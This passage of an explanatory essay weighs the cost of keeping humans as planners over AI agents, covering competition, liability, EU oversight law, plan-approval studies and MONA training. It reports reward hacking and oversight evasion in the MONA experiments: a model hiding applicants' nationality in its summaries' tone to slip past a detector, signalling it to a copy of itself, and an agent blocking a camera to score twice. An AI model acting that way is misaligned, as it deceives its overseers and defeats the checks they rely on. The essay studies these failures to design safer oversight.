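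Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time. In one scenario, machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Average income in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend, and for the next 75 years income is almost the same whether AI eventually takes over every task or people keep 3% of them. In another scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and full automation makes income infinite before 2060. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at those tasks.

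These results are preliminary, and they depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly machines took over work in the past. If the true rate was half as high, machines are estimated to improve faster than people by at least 0.1 percentage points a year, rather than at least 3.6. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Some economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a recent model allows runaway growth despite them if automation spreads fast enough.

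### Why competition might remove the planner

Even if human planning costs an economy little, a single firm could lose customers by keeping it. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users of agent AIs will outcompete users of tool AIs.

AI agents that act without human approval are faster and deliver what customers want. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive, and would be happier with a car that drove itself there. A person who must approve each action limits the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law shows. The faster the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing that person, even if the AI is worse in other ways.

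The second is that agents learn better, because they can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached professional level by imitating human games, but it surpassed people only after playing against itself and learning from the results.

The argument about speed counts against short assignments, because each one ends with a wait for a person, while the argument about learning counts against a short training horizon. A firm can use a model that learned from long games or projects and still assign it one subgoal at a time. It then gains from the better training but loses the safety benefit of rewarding only the present step. Many of Gwern's examples, such as an AI that chooses which photographs to learn from, don't involve the kind of planning that matters here, like choosing a company's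 strategy.

A firm can also avoid much of the delay by having people set limits in advance. A trading program can act within a thousandth of a second while people decide each morning what it may trade and how much it may lose. The program's subgoal is then to trade for a day within those limits.

Competition can also take longer than expected to make people a handicap. Gwern says that human errors were increasingly deciding games of advanced chess by around 2007, but in the 2014 tournament teams of humans and engines still had a small lead over engines playing alone. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to continue.

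Competition may weaken human control before eliminating it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparison of case studies, links competitive pressure to less time for ethical review, and warns that firms can keep their review procedures while those procedures lose influence. Similarly, an engineer with half as much time per subgoal may start accepting whatever the AI suggests next, even though her firm could still describe her as the planner.

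### Who pays for failures

A firm has a financial reason to keep a human planner if

s × Δp × D > c

where c is what the planner costs the firm, Δp is how much she reduces the chance of a failure, D is the damage a failure would do and s is the share of that damage the firm would pay for. Suppose human planning adds $10,000 to the cost of a migration and reduces the chance of a $2 million failure from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected $20,000 of damage, so it is worth having. But if customers would bear 70% of the damage, the firm saves only $6,000 and does better without it.

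Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about checking AI's work. AI keeps getting cheaper, while checking takes scarce human time, so firms profit from using unchecked systems and leave others to bear part of the risk. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their systems cause, so that careful firms don't lose out to reckless ones.

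Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging just one weak link in an economy can be very costly, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. Even a very large software company might be unable to pay for the damage.

Failures can also be expensive for the firm itself. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern attributes this to competition, which keeps trading firms from having many people in the process and may therefore make them slow to find out what has gone wrong.

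Customers can strengthen the case for human control by paying more for work they trust, but they usually can't see how carefully a firm planned. The firm has to convince them in some way, such as by promising to pay for mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms that can check and insure AI's work to gain an advantage, though their argument is theoretical. But they consider today's reliance on human oversight unstable, partly because experts who write down what they know create the data that trains their replacements. An engineer creates such data whenever she writes a subgoal or corrects a result.

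Under the recommended arrangement, people state what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the result. An AI could choose every subgoal in between. Liability and trust may therefore keep people responsible for the outcome without keeping them as planners.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for problems, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The article also includes a warning about people's tendency to rely too much on AI. The article doesn't require people to choose subgoals, so an AI planner could comply if a person could supervise and stop it.

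The rules are strictest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that, according to the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before these dates generally don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Most ordinary software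 work, including the date-library migration, falls outside the high-risk categories.

It is also unclear how strictly authorities will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that someone was supervising, but not that they would notice a mistake. In one study of Magentic-UI, people missed nearly half of the wrong answers.

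### Rules that bind every competitor

A rule for all firms can greatly reduce what each one loses by keeping human planners. Suppose two firms each earn $100 million a year with human planners. A firm that drops them saves $5 million, and if its rival keeps them, it also takes $20 million of profit from that rival. The first firm then earns:

| | Rival keeps human planners | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
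| First firm keeps them | $100 million | $80 million |
| First firm drops them | $125 million | $105 million |

The first firm earns $25 million more by dropping its planners, whatever its rival does. If a rule makes both firms keep their planners, each gives up only $5 million, because the other $20 million was the cost of keeping planners when a competitor did not.

The rule doesn't remove the remaining cost, and both firms would earn more if they both dropped their planners. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than $10 million of harm in total, including harm to other people. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of dilemmas for testing AI models, includes a version in which two AI companies both do better if they both automate jobs gradually, but a company that does so alone loses its clients. In that case, the firms themselves might welcome a rule.

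Without a rule, the risk to the firm itself may be the only restraint. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an AI race in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it more in every round, whatever the other company does. Its only drawback is a growing chance of losing everything at the end. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the race, a company that always takes the unsafe choice advances 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one that never does.

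Competition between countries is harder to restrain because no government has authority over all of them. Using a model that leaves out international rivalry, Sytsma estimates that enabling agents to begin multiplying a year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's output. A country that expected such a gain would have a strong reason to stay out of an agreement or to break it secretly.

A rule that people must choose the subgoals would also be hard to enforce, because the record of an assignment looks the same whether the engineer thought of the subgoal herself or copied an AI's suggestion.

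## Ways to lower the cost, and what each gives up

An engineer who copies an AI's suggested subgoals gets through more of them in a day than one who writes her own, but she no longer does all of the planning. Most ways of lowering the cost of human planning similarly require people to give up some of it. We can judge each one by which cost it reduces and whether a person still chooses the subgoals. For example, placing checkpoints where errors are most likely saves time and still lets the engineer choose, though larger savings usually require her to give up some of those choices.

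### Letting an AI draft the plan

In the 20-subgoal migration, the engineer spent 10 minutes on each subgoal. Suppose instead that an AI drafts all 20, she spends 30 minutes correcting the draft, a worker carries them out without stopping, and a final check takes 10 minutes. The migration then takes 640 minutes instead of 800, or 100 instead of 260 if the workers are ten times faster. The AI may also think of something she would have missed. But she can no longer change the plan when the worker discovers something unexpected.

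He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built a system called AMBIPOM for this kind of shared planning. An AI turns a question into a diagram in which each box is a subtask for one of four AI workers, and each arrow shows where a result is needed next. A person can change the diagram in ways that differ along three axes:

- **Mode:** editing the diagram directly, or describing the change in words for the AI to make.
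- **Scope:** changing the whole plan, or only a selected part.
- **Level:** making a single edit, such as deleting a box, or a larger one, such as merging several boxes or splitting one.

Thirteen people at an industrial research lab each worked on eight plans, which could contain errors, for questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They used the full system for four plans and a simpler version, which allowed only single edits and written feedback on the whole plan, for the other four. They rated editing the diagram as less mentally demanding with the full system (3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4). But their success rates work out to 33 correct answers out of 52 with the full system and 37 with the simpler one. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the extra tools improved the plans.

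The participants inspected intermediate results early in the session, but later they often accepted anything plausible, even though most had said they usually verify what an AI tells them. They still seemed to be in charge, since 169 of their 178 written messages told the AI what to change, such as "split this node".

He and colleagues also tested how well an AI can repair a plan when told what to fix. They damaged 200 correct plans in known ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, each with a written repair instruction. On the maths problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84% of the time when the AI rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it rewrote a selected part without seeing the rest. Letting it see the whole plan while changing only that part raised the figure to 66%. One participant in the user study had avoided whole-plan rewrites, comparing them to "rolling a dice". They were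 more reliable in the test, but the AI was given exact instructions, which a person can't write without first finding the fault.

### From planner to approver

As AI plans improve, the person has less to correct. He et al. had three models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty ones, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. A person reviewing GPT-5-mini's plans would find a fault in one out of 40, which makes it hard to keep reading carefully.

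Software developers already review many plans lightly. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through with little review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another barely read the code because they had already seen the plan. Either habit may be reasonable, but someone who skims the plan and also barely reads the code checks very little.

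People may also prefer to look at the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, 12 people in think-aloud sessions received both an AI's plan and its draft, and only four read the plan first.

An AI can still get useful information from a person who doesn't edit its plan. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a spreadsheet assistant that asked questions, proposed a plan and waited for approval. Only ten people changed the first plan, and two of them edited it directly, though 14 praised the option. But the participants answered 88 of the assistant's 99 questions. They stated 44% of their requirements in these answers, and only about 8% after seeing a plan.

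Having the assistant ask questions first took an average of 10.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 when it started work immediately, and the finished spreadsheets were similar. Most participants still preferred this approach. They supplied facts about their own budgets and schedules, which recovers some of the knowledge that planners leave out of their instructions. But they weren't the planners, because the assistant decided what to ask and which steps to take.

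Felder and colleagues designed a system, Waypoint, to make approval more demanding. Its plans list the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, the options it rejected, and anything it couldn't inspect. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on a passage or add a test that the work must pass. The researchers compared Waypoint with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex in a study of 16 developers. With Waypoint, the developers focused more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and they felt more in control. They also took longer, so careful approval uses up some of the time that the AI's draft saved.

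An engineer can check whether she is still planning by writing her own subgoals before reading the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for supervisors in general. If she always ends up using the AI's list, she is only approving plans and could save time by not writing her own.

### Deciding in advance when to ask

A person can also write rules that say when a worker must stop. In the migration, the engineer might let the worker convert any file with good tests, but require it to ask before it changes billing code or releases anything. If only a fraction f of the subgoals need her attention, the total time becomes

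T = N(w + fh)

With f at 10%, the migration takes 620 minutes instead of 800, or 80 minutes instead of 260 if the workers are ten times faster. It saves less time if the exceptions come when she is away. If two exceptions came at random times in the week, each would wait about 15 hours on average, so the migration could still take days.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a separate component that handles such rules for all of a firm's AI agents. Before making a payment, for example, an agent sends the component a request with the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The component either decides itself or passes the request to a person, and the agent continues once it has an answer. The firm's rules specify when to involve a person, which person to involve, what they do (approve, correct or only observe)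 and how the request reaches them, such as by email or chat.

Cheng and Cheng's approach lets a firm change a rule once for every agent and keep all the decisions in one record, an advantage over writing approval steps into each program. But they describe only a design and report no experiment on whether it saves time or catches mistakes.

If the engineer writes only rules about when to stop, an AI planner has to choose the subgoals. She can keep that choice by writing all the subgoals in advance, with a test for each, and having a task board release each one once the previous one has passed. She then doesn't have to be present, but she can't revise later subgoals in light of earlier results unless something triggers a stopping rule.

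Rules also fail to cover cases nobody foresaw. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the firm may be able to automate them. This is risky when approval has become a habit. Suppose an engineer approves 100 similar actions in a row. If she would have caught every error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. If she catches only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the error rate could be as high as 22%. A firm should measure how many planted errors its reviewers catch before it treats their approvals as evidence of safety.

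### Putting human foresight into training

MONA, the one-step training method that removes the incentive to write easy tests, moves the human judgement to an earlier stage. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It works like this:

1. The worker takes one step, such as writing tests.
2. An overseer judges how useful that step will be for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to.
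3. Training adds this judgement to any immediate reward and strengthens or weakens the behaviour behind that step.
4. The worker takes its next step, and nothing it earns there affects the score of the previous one.

Instead of counting later rewards, as ordinary training does, MONA favours the action with the highest

r₁ + a₁

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's judgement. The worker can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

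Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in the main experiments. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. Programs from the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on tests it hadn't seen.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The experimenters penalised any mention of nationality, but they had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and the software that checked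 for nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. An agent with a long training horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could score twice, and MONA's one-step agent did not. When the experimenters made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still succeeded without cheating.

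The reward that MONA gave up in these settings was worth nothing, because it came from writing weak tests, using forbidden information and blocking a camera. In other work, some of the lost reward would be valuable. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it.

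A worker trained with MONA doesn't have to wait for a person after each step, because the overseer judges its steps during training. She can also spend longer on each judgement, since the delay occurs only in training. But her judgement still limits the result. By the formula for choosing among plans, if her ratings correlate at 0.5 with the true values, a worker that always takes the step she would rate highest gains only half as much as it would with a perfect judge. The worker may well do better than she would alone, because it can think of more options, but it can't learn to value a step for reasons she doesn't see.

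Letting the overseer see the results would raise this ceiling, but it can bring the cheating back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the decision of a fixed copy of the model. The worker soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. For example, the programming model could write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A model trained with MONA could still have long-term aims from other sources. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought better monitoring was enough for those, but recommended studying it for much more capable systems.

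All their experiments used language models or simple programs as overseers instead of people, so the results show what the method does with a given judgement, but not how well people would provide one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested the camera setting with approval that software had learned from examples, a small step towards a more realistic overseer. In the original project's published data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact approval never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated either, but it produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

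This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original project, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might have made the agents more useful, or brought the cheating back.

### What the reviewer has to know

Process-based supervision, as Byrnes describes it, is essentially the same idea. In his account, judging proposals in advance works only if the AI does its thinking where it can't reach the internet or influence people, and if each judgement affects only the thinking since the previous proposal. The thinking can last for hours and be incomprehensible to people.

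Byrnes expects the cost to come mainly from what reviewers don't know. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question may be vital or pointless, and a reviewer who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Since training rewards only her approval, she would have to pick out the one useful question from thousands that look similar. To do that, she might have to repeat much of the project herself.

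The problem is worse when the AI needs to learn something. Byrnes imagines it asking to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of a rule. The reviewer can't see whether it is unsure, so she rewards requests that would resolve the doubts she thinks it has. The AI then learns to make those requests, which may not be the ones it needs.

Byrnes thinks this cost may have been zero for the AI of 2023, but he is concerned about much more capable systems. The MONA experiments don't settle the matter, because two-step tasks and a small grid require almost no background knowledge. Overseers could study each proposal for longer or use AI to help them, but both remedies have limits. A human planner has an advantage over Byrnes's reviewer because she chose the subgoal and knows why it matters. If she saves time by no longer planning, she will gradually lose that knowledge, and her judgements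 will also become less useful for training.

The table compares the main remedies:

| Remedy | Cost reduced | Human authority kept | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI drafts the plan, and a person edits or approves it | Writing subgoals and waiting between them | Consent to the plan, and a share in the planning if the person really changes it | People read less carefully as plans improve |
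| A person writes all the subgoals and their tests in advance | Waiting between subgoals | Choice of every subgoal | The plan can't adapt to results, and weak tests let faulty work through |
| A person writes rules for when to stop and ask | Waiting and demands on attention | Limits on the work and decisions in the listed cases | Nobody foresees every case, and an AI may choose the subgoals in between |
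| Overseers judge each step during training (MONA) | Waiting while the worker is in use | Influence over which kinds of step the worker learns to take | The overseers' judgement limits the result, and tricks within one step remain possible |
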